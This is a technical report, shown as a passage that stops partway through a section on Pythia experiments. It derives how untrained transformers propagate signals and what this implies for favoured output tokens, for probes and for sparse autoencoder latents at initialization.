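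Signal propagation theory could supply the missing step-0 weights, because it predicts the lengths used to compute λ. In an untrained model, the attention output is nearly at right angles to the existing stream. λ is 0.16 if the output is 0.3 times as long as the stream, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. For ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues already use attention patterns that contain only the mask and the distance penalties, which approximate the patterns in an untrained model. Replacing the measured λ with predicted values would give a full prediction for step 0.

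They also show that a causal mask and residual connections don't guarantee a U-shape. In a three-token example where the middle token attends almost only to itself, and the last token almost only to the middle one, the tokens' influences are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. At step 0, small query and key weights keep attention nearly uniform, which rules out such a pattern. The U-shape at step 0 therefore depends on these small weights as well as on the architecture.

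### How well the assumptions hold

Attention is nearly uniform in these untrained models because their query and key weights are small. For Qwen2-0.5B with a weight standard deviation of 0.02, β is about 0.13 at 2,048 tokens, although much wider models could start well above that. Chowdhury instead argues that attention becomes uniform because random scores shrink to zero as the heads get wider, but Sakai and colleagues proved that they don't under the usual √d divisor.

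Small departures from uniform attention have little effect on the predicted structure. In the GPT-2-style model, the 31% spread of the attention weights multiplies the cosine √(i/j) by about 0.91, which lowers the average over all pairs from 0.67 to 0.61. The order of the similarities stays the same on average, which is why adjacency scores can be close to 1 in real untrained models.

Leaving out the MLPs affects the variance law more than the influence profile. An MLP can't move influence from one position to another, but the similarity that ReLU and GELU create between tokens doesn't shrink under averaging. If the tokens have a similarity of 0.3 after the first MLP, the squared length of the next attention output is 0.3 + 0.7/i, which falls from 1 at position 1 to within 10% of its final value of 0.3 by position 24. In deeper layers, position should therefore show up less in the length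 of the attention output and more in small differences that earlier layers left in the residual stream. The adjacency score doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on the order of the similarities, not their size.

The influence formula also assumes that a layer passes on derivatives equally well at every position. Normalization violates this assumption because it divides the derivative by the length of the residual stream vector, which varies with position. After the first attention layer of the GPT-2-style model, this vector is nearly 13 times as long at position 1 as at position 512, so the next normalization reduces the first token's influence much more than that of token 512. An MLP with ReLU then adds about 0.19 to the squared length at every position, which reduces the ratio of the two lengths to about 1.2. The assumption is therefore more realistic for complete blocks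 than for the attention-only model in which Chowdhury makes it.

Another problem is that the formula adds the strengths of routes directly, as if all routes changed the output in the same direction. In a random network, routes that use attention at different layers pass through different random matrices, so their effects are nearly at right angles and the squares of their strengths add instead. Adding squares changes the profile in the four-token example from 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39 to 0.25, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.42. In a 24-layer model, it would make the last token stand out from its neighbour about five times as much. The order of the positions stays the same, so the rank correlation can't show which way of adding is right.

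A derivative measures how the output responds to a tiny change in one input vector, not how accurately a model retrieves information. In trained models, it agrees well with a cruder test of influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues set each token's embedding to zero in turn and measured the change in the output, and the average distance between the resulting profile and the derivative profile was only 0.06. But a token can change the output without the model using it correctly, and an untrained model can't retrieve anything. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that the derivative profile predicts accuracy.

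Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that training data matters too. They trained small attention networks to find the label of a matching item among eight, then moved the correct item to different positions. When the correct item had been equally likely to appear anywhere during training, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly, but accuracy was not U-shaped across positions. It was U-shaped only when the networks had position encodings and their training data had placed the correct item at the beginning or the end.

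## Predicting the shared direction and the favoured tokens

An untrained model's output depends on position, and it also favours certain tokens. On random inputs, the model ranks some tokens first thousands of times more often than expected by chance. This happens because the final vectors of unrelated sequences point partly in the same direction (across-sequence similarity), so tokens whose unembedding vectors lie close to that direction get high scores on almost every input.

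### Favourite tokens in random GPT-2 models

*Transformers Are Born Biased* fed sequences of uniformly random tokens to untrained models and recorded which token had the highest score at the last position. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an unbiased model would rank each token first on 0.002% of inputs. In a GPT-2-style model with 12 blocks and a width of 768, the most frequent top-ranked token came first on 2.6% to 6.75% of inputs, depending on the seed and the sequence length. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, 24 blocks and a width of 2,048, the range was 3.95% to 10.2%. These rates are more than 1,000 times the unbiased rate. The paper also reports a factor of 58.5, which is much smaller because it uses a different baseline, the frequency of the most common token in a random sample of the same size, where a few tokens repeat by chance.

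The favoured token depended on the seed, even though all seeds used the same embedding and unembedding matrices. The larger model's favoured token was 23062 at every sequence length with one seed and 20694 at every length with another. The smaller model's favoured token was the same at all three lengths with one seed but different at each length with the other.

To connect the favoured tokens to a shared direction, the paper averaged the normalized final vectors of 2,000 random sequences in each of 100 untrained models. In 76% of the models, the token that scored highest on this average vector was also the most frequent prediction. Near ties could explain much of the remaining 24%. If two tokens are almost equally well aligned with the shared direction, sampling noise or a slightly longer unembedding vector can determine which one the model predicts more often.

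### MLPs create the direction and attention amplifies it

The paper then removed one type of layer at a time, with random Gaussian vectors in place of the embeddings. After 12 blocks, the average cosine similarity between the last tokens of different sequences was:

| Layers in the model | Across-sequence similarity |
|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 0.46 |
| MLPs only | 0.25 |
| Attention only | 0.0001 |

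Symmetry explains why the value for attention alone was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If every input vector changes sign, the queries and keys do too, so their products and the attention weights stay the same. The values also change sign, so the output does too. For symmetric random inputs, the outputs therefore average to exactly zero whatever the model's weights are, and different sequences share no direction. Attention still makes the tokens within one sequence more similar, but each sequence collapses towards its own direction.

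An MLP with ReLU or GELU breaks this symmetry because the average output of its hidden units isn't zero. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) proved a general version of this result for classifiers with one wide hidden layer, no biases and inputs centred on zero. Before training, such a classifier favours some classes if and only if the average output of its hidden units is nonzero. They also showed that greater depth strengthens an existing preference but can't create one.

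Once the MLPs have created a small shared component, attention amplifies it by averaging away everything else. The paper derives the size of this effect for a simplified case, a ReLU MLP followed by uniform attention over T tokens, with no residual connections. After the MLP, any two tokens have a similarity of 1/π, whether or not they come from the same sequence. If each vector has length 1, the averages of two different sequences have an inner product of 1/π, because every pair of tokens contributes that amount. The squared length of each average is slightly larger, because it also includes each token's product with itself:

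```
inner product of two averages   =  1/π
squared length of one average   =  1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T
cosine similarity               =  T / (T + π − 1)
```

For T = 128 this gives a similarity of 0.98, which matches the paper's measurement. A second MLP in place of the attention layer raised the similarity only to 0.49. In a full model the amplification is weaker, because the residual stream keeps each token's own vector.

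### A forecast for the 12-layer model

The paper explains the ablation results but doesn't predict them numerically. This report calculates the forecast below from the constants listed in the paper's appendix.

The weights follow GPT-2's original recipe, with a standard deviation of 0.02, or 0.02/√24 for the matrices that write to the residual stream. The inputs to GELU again have a variance of 0.307. GELU is the sum of a straight line, x/2, and a function that is symmetric around zero. The straight line contributes a term proportional to ρ, and the symmetric part contributes a constant and even powers of ρ:

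- The mean of GELU's output is 0.107 and its mean square is 0.1065, so the constant is 0.107²/0.1065 = 0.108.
- The coefficient of ρ is (0.307/4)/0.1065 = 0.721.
- The coefficients must sum to one, which leaves 0.171, nearly all of it on ρ².

*Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) derives the exact formula for GELU. This approximation is accurate to within a few thousandths for positive similarities:

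```
f(ρ) ≈ 0.108 + 0.721·ρ + 0.171·ρ²
```

The constant depends strongly on the size of GELU's input. Without LayerNorm, the inputs in the first block would have a standard deviation of only about 0.011. GELU is almost a straight line over that range, so the constant would be below 0.0001.

The MLP adds 3,072 × (0.0004/24) × 0.1065 = 0.00545 to the squared length q. In a long context, attention adds only the component that all tokens share, which is ρ times 768 × 0.0004 × 768 × (0.0004/24), or 0.00393ρ. One block is then

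```
attention:  q ← q + 0.00393·ρ      p ← p + 0.00393·ρ
MLP:        q ← q + 0.00545        p ← p + 0.00545·f(ρ)
```

where ρ = p/q is recomputed before each step. The embeddings set the starting values q = 0.0004 and p = 0. In the first block, attention has nothing to amplify, and the MLP raises the similarity to 0.00545 × 0.108/0.00585 = 0.10. Repeating the update gives:

| After block | MLPs only | Full model |
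|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Measured after block 12 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The forecast has no fitted parameters. It predicts that the two curves separate at the second block, as the measured curves do.

Part of the remaining difference for the full model comes from assuming an infinite context. With a finite context, the attention output also contains an average of the individual tokens, which is shared within a sequence but not across sequences. Tracking similarity within and across sequences separately, still without the causal mask, lowers the prediction to about 0.48 for 1,024 tokens and 0.39 for 64. At width 768, the random draw of a single matrix can also change the squared length of the shared component by about 5%, which changes the final similarity by roughly 0.02.

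### From similarity to token frequency

A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding vector with the final vector. The component of the final vector that all inputs share gives each token a fixed head start or handicap, and the rest gives it a score that changes with the input. If we scale the scores to have variance 1, the score of token v is

```
score of v  =  √ρ · a_v  +  √(1 − ρ) · b_v
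```

where a_v is fixed by the weights, b_v varies with the input, and both behave like standard Gaussian numbers. The ratio of the two variances is ρ/(1 − ρ). Francazi and colleagues use the same ratio to measure how strongly an untrained classifier favours some classes.

Among 50,000 tokens, the largest a_v is typically about 4.2. The highest score on any one input is also about 4.2, because it is also the largest of 50,000 Gaussian numbers. At ρ = 0.48, the token with the largest a_v has an average score of 0.69 × 4.2 = 2.9, so its variable part must add another 1.3 to reach 4.2. The variable part has a standard deviation of 0.72 and exceeds 1.3 on about 4% of inputs. For a token with a_v = 0, the variable part would have to be 5.8 standard deviations above its mean to reach 4.2.

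The same steps work for the larger model. Its weights have the same standard deviation, so its greater width raises the variance of GELU's inputs from 0.307 to 0.819 and the constant in f(ρ) from 0.108 to 0.174. This helps explain why the larger model has stronger preferences. The table compares the rough predictions with the frequencies measured in the paper.

| Model | Tokens | Predicted similarity | Predicted top-token frequency | Measured, two seeds |
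|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks, width 768 | 64 | 0.39 | 2.5% | 2.6%, 3.0% |
| 12 blocks, width 768 | 1,024 | 0.48 | 4% | 5.2%, 6.75% |
| 24 blocks, width 2,048 | 1,024 | 0.63 | 9% | 6.35%, 10.2% |

Exact agreement would be a coincidence, because the frequency depends on how well the best token aligns with the shared direction. If the largest a_v were 4.0 instead of 4.2, the prediction in the second row would be about 3%, and if it were 4.6, about 8%. Two seeds per setting are also too few to test the average. But the theory correctly predicts the size of the effect and its growth with context length and model size.

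A token can often rank first without receiving a high probability. The abstract of *Transformers Are Born Biased* says some tokens have probabilities orders of magnitude larger, but the paper's measurements count how often a token ranks first. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that when the scores are Gaussian with variance s², the softmax gives each token the uniform probability times a random factor e^(z − s²/2), where z is its score. The final normalization fixes s² regardless of depth. In the 12-block model s² is 0.307, so the favourite's average probability is about five times the uniform value, or 0.009%, although it ranks first on several percent of inputs.

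That paper also points out that under μP and related recipes, the output distribution gets closer to uniform as width grows. If the unembedding matrix starts at zero, as some researchers recommend, the distribution is exactly uniform. Such a model favours no token at step 0, but its final vectors can still share a direction.

### Why a LLaMA-style model has almost no favourite

The third model in *Transformers Are Born Biased* is a small LLaMA-2-style transformer, also with 12 blocks and a width of 768. Its most common top prediction appeared on only 0.06% to 0.09% of inputs. With 10,000 sequences and a vocabulary of 32,000, the most common token in a perfectly uniform model would reach 0.04% or 0.05% by chance. The favoured token also changed with every sequence length for both seeds, which looks more like noise than a stable preference. The paper nevertheless counts the result as evidence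 that the preference is robust across architectures, since every value passes its significance test. The GPT-2-style model of the same size had a top-token frequency 29 to 96 times as high under the same conditions.

The most likely explanation is the activation function. LLaMA models use SwiGLU, which computes two numbers for each hidden unit, u and v, from the same input but with independent random weights. It passes u through SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU, and multiplies the result by v. For two tokens with similarity ρ, the average product of their hidden values splits into two factors because the weights are independent:

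```
E[SiLU(u)·v · SiLU(u′)·v′]  =  E[SiLU(u)·SiLU(u′)] · E[v·v′]
```

The second factor is proportional to ρ. If m(ρ) stands for the first factor, the similarity after the MLP is

```
f(ρ) = ρ · m(ρ) / m(1)
```

For orthogonal inputs, this is zero. The SiLU outputs still have a positive average, but v is as likely to be positive as negative, and its sign for one input is independent of its sign for an orthogonal one, so the shared component cancels. The same argument holds for any other activation function, including ReLU, as long as the other factor is linear with independent weights and no bias.

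*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives this update and calculates m(0) ≈ 0.006 and m(1) ≈ 0.100 for a weight variance of 1/(3 × width), which is close to the GPT-2 value at width 768. SiLU without the linear factor would therefore turn orthogonal inputs into vectors with a similarity of 0.06. With the linear factor, orthogonal inputs stay orthogonal and small positive similarities shrink. An input similarity of 0.1 becomes about 0.015, and 0.5 becomes about 0.25. This damping has little effect in the paper's post-norm models because the MLP's output is small compared with the residual stream.

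Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, reach a related result by studying gradients. They calculate how similar a two-layer network's gradients are for different inputs, because this similarity determines how fast the network trains. With plain ReLU, the gradient similarities contain a term that is the same for every pair of inputs of equal length. This term comes from the same nonzero average that creates the shared direction in the activations. Adding a linear factor multiplies each gradient similarity by the similarity of the two inputs, so the term disappears when the inputs are orthogonal.

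At finite width, the cancellation is imperfect because the two weight vectors of a hidden unit are never exactly orthogonal. This leaves a small shared component that attention can amplify, which could account for some of the LLaMA-style model's slight excess over chance. But no experiment has isolated the effect of the activation function, and the two small models also differ in normalization, vocabulary and whether the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied. Replacing only SwiGLU with GELU in the LLaMA-style model would test the effect directly.

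SwiGLU also doesn't stop tokens within a sequence from becoming more similar. Wang and colleagues found that causal attention still raised within-sequence similarity in untrained 48-layer models with SwiGLU, as their theory predicted.

Real text may also produce a shared direction that random tokens don't, because its repeated words give different texts a starting similarity of about 0.014, which attention can amplify. For the LLaMA-style model, the same equations give an across-sequence similarity of roughly 0.7 after 12 blocks, because SwiGLU's outputs are too small to offset attention. This prediction is untested and assumes uniform attention and long contexts. If it holds, a LLaMA-style model that shows no preference on random tokens could still have a strong shared direction on ordinary text.

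### What the seed determines

The equations predict how similar the final vectors are, but not the direction they share, which varies between initializations. In *Mind the Gap: Understanding the Modality Gap in Multi-modal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Liang and colleagues (2022) initialized a model 25 times, passed the same image captions through each version and plotted the outputs. Each initialization produced its own narrow cone of vectors, separate from the others. They found the same pattern with image networks and text transformers, and with random noise as input.

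The favourite token also can't be predicted without the weights. Every token has the same chance of being the favourite before the weights are drawn, so averaging over many seeds hides the preference. Francazi and colleagues illustrate this with untrained convolutional networks that classify photographs as cats or dogs. With ReLU and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each group of units), a typical network assigned nearly all the photographs to one class, but across seeds each class was the favourite equally often. With tanh and average pooling, most networks split the photographs about evenly.

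Greater width makes the similarity of two inputs predictable, but the share of inputs assigned to a particular class still depends on the seed. One wide model is therefore enough to check a predicted similarity, whereas checking a predicted token frequency requires many seeds.

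## Deriving what probes and sparse autoencoders should see

Signal propagation theory predicts similarities between activation vectors, but interpretability researchers mostly measure other things, such as probe accuracy or the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Several of these measurements depend on the activations only through the matrix of pairwise similarities, so in principle the theory can predict them too.

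No one seems to have published a derivation of probe accuracy or SAE latents for an untrained transformer. The steps below use published results on linear decoders, dictionary learning and random networks, but the single-token argument and the worked examples are this report's own.

### PCA, CKA and ridge probes

Let K be the similarity matrix of n inputs, and let K̄ be the same matrix computed after subtracting the average activation from every vector.

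Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. If the rows of X̄ are the n centred activations, the variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of X̄ᵀX̄/n. The matrix X̄X̄ᵀ, which is K̄ times the width d, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as X̄ᵀX̄. If u is an eigenvector of X̄X̄ᵀ with nonzero eigenvalue λ, multiplying X̄X̄ᵀu = λu by X̄ᵀ shows that X̄ᵀu is an eigenvector of X̄ᵀX̄ with the same eigenvalue. K̄ therefore determines the whole PCA spectrum.

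Skipping the centring step changes the result a lot. If all vectors have q = 1 and every pair has similarity ρ, then K has one eigenvalue of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and all the others are 1 − ρ. For the final vectors of the 12-block GPT-2-style model, ρ is close to 0.5, so uncentred PCA would assign about half of the sum of the eigenvalues to a single component, the shared direction that produces the favoured tokens. *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks* (2022) similarly warns that uncentred activations can produce very large eigenvalues that are typically uninformative.

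Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score for comparing two sets of activations on the same inputs. The linear version multiplies the two centred similarity matrices entry by entry, sums the products and rescales the result so that identical matrices score 1. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that this score also measures how well linear decoders trained on the two sets agree, on average over random targets. Two very wide untrained models with different seeds have nearly the same similarity matrix on a small set of inputs, so their CKA should be close to 1 although neither has learned anything.

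A ridge probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its best weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations, so its predictions need only inner products:

```
prediction for x  =  average target  +  k(x)ᵀ · (K̄ + μI)⁻¹ · z
```

Here z contains the centred training targets, μ sets the penalty, and k(x) contains the centred inner products of the new input with the training inputs. Rotating all the activations leaves every prediction the same.

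For a concrete case, suppose that two occurrences of the same token have a similarity of 0.9 and any two different tokens have a similarity of 0.3. A probe with a negligible penalty learns to detect one token from c occurrences each of a few token types (entries in the vocabulary). On a new occurrence, its prediction moves from the average target towards the correct one by a fraction

```
0.6·c / (0.6·c + 0.1)
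```

which is 86% for one training example per type and 98% for ten. The probe can learn any other property that depends only on the token type, such as whether a word is usually a noun, in the same way. But it can't apply such a property to new types. A new type has a similarity of 0.3 to every training input, so the probe gives all new types the same answer. Testing a probe on token types that were absent from its training data would therefore remove this source of success.

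Linear probes can work well on random features. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), probes on an untrained convolutional network classified handwritten digits with 2% error, compared with 8% for a probe on the raw images. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a general reason in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. A sufficiently wide random feature map approximates a fixed kernel, so a linear probe can recover any property that the kernel can express. In their simulation, fixed random cosines turned two hidden variables into 256 inputs for a small ReLU network. When the untrained network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe on it recovered both variables almost perfectly.

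They also propose running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the activations' variance the hidden variables explain. This reverse score was about 0.2 for the wide untrained networks. For networks of width 1,024 trained to output the variables, it was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without, although the ordinary probe scored 1.00 in both cases. The reverse score is also a function of K̄, because it is the share of the variance along the hidden variables. In the token example, token identity explains 0.6/0.7, or 86%, of the centred variance, so a high reverse score for token identity would not be evidence of learning either.

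### Rotating the activations and the dictionary together

The columns of an SAE's decoder make up its dictionary. The standard SAE minimizes

```
average of  |W·z + b − x|²  +  2λ · (sum of the latents z)
with        z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)
```

where the columns of W have length 1. Now apply a rotation R to every activation, and let the SAE's weights rotate with them, so that W becomes RW, b becomes Rb and W_enc becomes W_enc·Rᵀ. The encoder computes the same inner products as before, so every latent has the same value on every input. The reconstruction errors rotate without changing length. Each possible SAE for the original activations therefore has a counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same loss and the same latents.

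Two sets of activations with the same width and the same similarity matrix differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so the best achievable latents are the same for both. Shifting all the activations doesn't matter either, because the biases can absorb the shift. The argument also covers TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents, because their encoders use the same inner products.

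Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the same conclusion by solving for the best dictionary and substituting it into the loss. If Z is the table of latents with one row per input, and Z̄ is its centred version, the problem becomes to minimize

```
trace[ (λI + Z̄Z̄ᵀ)⁻¹ · d·K̄ ]  +  sum of all entries of ZZᵀ
```

This expression depends on the transformer only through K̄. Dorrell derives the formula for the penalty on the sum of latents and shows that it still holds with a ReLU encoder, but the derivation doesn't cover TopK.

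The same dictionary can even be useful for two trained models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) reports that the residual streams of independently trained copies of small transformers differ by essentially a random rotation. After fitting one rotation to a single batch of activations, McCann could transfer SAE dictionaries between models without retraining.

The similarity matrix determines the best solutions, but not which one a training run reaches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. A theory based on K̄ can therefore predict how latents typically behave, such as how many token types activate them, but it cannot list the individual latents.

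### Adam and single neurons

The rotation argument extends to training if the optimizer treats all directions alike. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth et al., 2020) proves a version of this for networks whose first layer starts from a rotationally symmetric random distribution. When such a network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), what it learns depends only on the similarity matrix of its inputs and on their labels. An SAE must reproduce the activations themselves, so its decoder needs a symmetric starting distribution too. Each gradient step then rotates along with the data.

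Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs and transformers, lacks this rotational symmetry. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, so the result depends on the coordinate axes. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, describes a test that involves rotating a network's parameters, training it and rotating them back. This gives the same model as training without the rotation if the optimizer is SGD, but a different one if it is Adam.

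Extremely large values in a few coordinates affect trained transformers more than untrained ones. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found such values in the residual stream of a trained model with 200 million parameters. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for Gaussian numbers and higher if extreme values are common. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations randomly. Changing the normalization did not remove the effect, and tests showed that numerical precision was an unlikely cause, so they provisionally attributed it to the Adam optimizer.

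At step 0, the residual stream has no special coordinates, because Gaussian matrices write everything in it and rotating all of them gives an equally probable model. (LayerNorm's mean subtraction is a tiny exception.) The residual stream's kurtosis should therefore be about 3. The distribution of SAE results over seeds should also depend only on the similarity matrix, even if the SAE is trained with Adam. Adam is a bigger problem in comparisons between this baseline and a trained model, whose activations may be aligned with the axes on which Adam operates.

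The argument doesn't apply to claims about single neurons, because a rotation mixes neurons. Inside an MLP, ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, so those units are not interchangeable with other directions. The theory can predict what a randomly chosen unit does, but not which unit responds most to a given word.

### Why copies of a token stay similar

Nearly uniform attention over a long context adds almost the same average to every token's vector, and the MLP then processes each token separately. If a token's vector depends only on its identity and a shared average before a block, the same is true after the block, and by induction at every depth. For very long contexts drawn from the same kind of text, the average hardly differs between sequences.

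In the GPT-2-style model with the original, smaller output matrices, we can estimate how much the context matters by comparing two copies of a token in different random sequences, ignoring position embeddings. The token's own vector contributes 0.0004 to the squared length, and averaging 1,024 unrelated tokens contributes about 0.000004, so the two copies still have a similarity of 0.99 after the first attention layer. With 16 tokens to average, the context contributes 0.00027, and the similarity drops to about 0.6. Under a causal mask, single-token structure should therefore be weakest near the beginning of a sequence.

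The argument needs changes for models with learned position embeddings, which give the same token a different starting vector at each position. It also needs changes above the entropy collapse threshold, where a token's vector depends partly on the few random tokens it attends to.

When PCA or an SAE subtracts the average, it removes any vector shared by all tokens, which makes rank collapse less of an obstacle. Distinguishing token types then depends on whether the remaining differences between types are larger than the differences between occurrences of one type.

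### The strongest activations of a random unit

The values 0.9 and 0.3 from the probe example are illustrative, since the actual ones depend on the model and the text. For a unit with random Gaussian weights of variance 1/d, the pre-activations (weighted sums of the activation's entries) for different inputs are jointly Gaussian, with the similarity matrix as their covariance. With q = 1, the pre-activation u for one occurrence of a token can therefore be written as

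```
u  =  √0.3 · g  +  √0.6 · a  +  √0.1 · e
```

where g, a and e are independent standard Gaussian numbers. All inputs share g, all occurrences of one token type share a, and e is different for every occurrence. Two occurrences of the same token then have a covariance of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and two different tokens have 0.3.

The g term raises or lowers every pre-activation of the unit by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which inputs rank highest. Among 50,000 token types, the largest value of a is typically about 4.2, followed by 4.0 and 3.9. After scaling by √0.6, the gap between the top two types is about 0.18, while occurrences of one type vary with a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32, so the top types overlap somewhat.

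If each token type occurs 100 times, there are 5 million inputs. Of the 20 that activate the unit most strongly, roughly half typically come from a single type and the rest from about six others. If copies of a token had a similarity of 0.99, nearly all 20 would usually come from one type. If every occurrence instead had its own unrelated vector, as in the Gaussian-embedding control of Heap and colleagues, the 20 inputs would almost always come from 20 different types.

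A researcher who looks only at the strongest examples could easily label such a unit "responds to this word", although it was not trained to respond to anything. With real text, common tokens would make up more of the top 20 because they have more chances to reach it.

Random units also score nearly as well as trained ones on some SAE metrics. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at random values and used its five most useful latents to detect known properties. It did only 3% to 8% worse than a fully trained SAE. However, they used a trained transformer, whose activations had more structure to detect than an untrained transformer's would.

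### One latent per token

An SAE can do better than a random unit by aligning a latent with the direction of one token type. In the example, the part of the activation specific to a type has a squared length of 0.6 times the width. At width 512, an aligned latent therefore has a pre-activation of √(0.6 × 512) ≈ 17.5 on its own token. Its pre-activations on other tokens are random with a standard deviation of about 0.84, so the highest among 50,000 types is only around 3.5. A threshold between 3.5 and 17.5 makes the latent active on exactly one token type. At width 4,096, the pre-activation on its own token would be about 50.

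If it had one such latent for every type, the SAE could explain 86% of the centred variance with one active latent per input. This is an extreme case of superposition, with 50,000 directions in far fewer dimensions and only one active at a time. The structure comes from the random embedding table, and the untrained layers largely preserve it.

Dorrell's analysis of very wide SAEs also favours latents of this kind. If an input activates two latents, the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by adding a third that points directly at the input. In the limit, each ray of data (all the points in one direction from the bias vector) gets its own latent. If all copies of a token had nearly the same vector, they would lie close to one ray. Because the copies differ slightly, a very wide SAE could split the token's latent into several, but each would still respond only to that token.

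The SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on Pythia-6.9b each have 262,144 latents, which is 64 for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions and about five for each token type. An SAE with far fewer latents than types would have to ignore rare tokens or combine several in one latent. In an untrained model, every pair of different types is equally similar, so the types combined in a latent should have no common meaning.

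Heap and colleagues found that the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers tend to respond to one or a few token types. They suggested that random networks might either preserve superposition already in the input or create it, and left deciding between these explanations to future work. The single-token argument is a version of the first explanation.

### Many inputs in a few thousand dimensions

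The infinite-width limit predicts each entry of the similarity matrix with an error of about 1/√d. For a few inputs, this error is small enough to give accurate eigenvalues. But SAEs train on far more inputs than the activations have dimensions. Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens, or about 24,000 for every dimension of Pythia-6.9b. With that many inputs, the small errors in the entries add up and make the eigenvalues inaccurate.

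Random embeddings are the simplest example. The theory predicts that their similarity matrix is the identity, with every eigenvalue equal to 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the actual nonzero eigenvalues for n vectors of width d lie roughly between (1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))². A similar calculation gives an expected CKA of about 1/(1 + n/d) between two seeds. At width 4,096:

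| Number of token types | Nonzero eigenvalues | CKA between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width prediction | all 1 | 1 |
| 41 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 410 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 0 to 4 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 6.2 to 20.2 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the other 45,904 eigenvalues are exactly zero because 50,000 vectors can't be independent in 4,096 dimensions. The same two untrained models can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 or 0.08, depending on how many inputs the researcher uses. The low value also means no single rotation could align their full vocabularies, so the dictionary transfer that McCann reports for trained models should fail between untrained ones.

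Probes have the same problem. With a few types, the output of the probe in the earlier example moved 98% of the way to the correct target. With all 50,000 types at width 4,096, it would move only about 7% of the way, even with unlimited training examples, so the theory's prediction fails for the regression score. The prediction still holds for classification, because the probe's output for the correct token would be more than ten times its highest typical output for any other token, and a classifier with a well-chosen threshold would remain accurate.

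Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived how the spectrum changes when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the width. In a deep fully connected network, each random layer adds Marchenko–Pastur noise, which the infinite-width limit leaves out. Their predictions agreed with measured spectra on synthetic data and CIFAR-10.

The closest published result on probes is in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, where Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the test error of a ridge probe on a deep untrained network, again with inputs and widths growing together. The proof requires Gaussian inputs and a target computed from the same hidden layers as the probe's features. For other targets, they conjecture a formula that closely matched simulations in 1,000 dimensions. The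 error could peak when the number of training examples was near the input dimension or the network's width. A probe trained on a few thousand examples from a model of width 4,096 may be close to such a peak if its ridge penalty is small.

Neither result applies directly to a language model. Both assume fully connected layers and activation functions that average to zero, which excludes ordinary ReLU and GELU. Repeated tokens also violate Fan and Wang's assumption that inputs are nearly orthogonal.

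### Why average similarity doesn't determine sparsity

The full similarity matrix contains everything an SAE can use, but signal propagation theory usually tracks only its averages, q and p. These can miss the structure that produces single-token latents. In the example with 50,000 equally common types, the average similarity of two random inputs is 0.3 + 0.6/50,000, or 0.300012. If every occurrence had a fresh random vector, the average would be 0.3. No practical measurement of the average could distinguish the two cases, although an SAE would find single-token latents only in the first. Predicting latents therefore requires separate similarity values for pairs of the same token and pairs of different tokens.

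The mean and covariance of the activations are not enough to predict SAE results either. Heap and colleagues generated toy data in which each input combined a few active features, and compared it with Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation. At the same level of explained variance, SAEs trained on the Gaussian data had much denser latents.

Passing both datasets through an untrained MLP made this difference much smaller, which suggests that random MLPs produce some sparsity whatever their input. The single-token argument predicts which tokens activate a latent but doesn't account for this effect, so an SAE's sparsity and reconstruction error on a real untrained model may also depend on what the MLPs add.

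## Testing sparse autoencoders and probes on random transformers

The single-token argument predicts that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on an untrained transformer will find latents for one token or a few, in deep layers as well as shallow ones. Such latents are easy to describe, so their auto-interpretability scores should be high. Heap and colleagues ran the largest experiment that bears on this prediction.

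### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers also published the step-0 weights. They compared each trained model with three null models: the step-0 model, the re-randomized model, and the re-randomized model with trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

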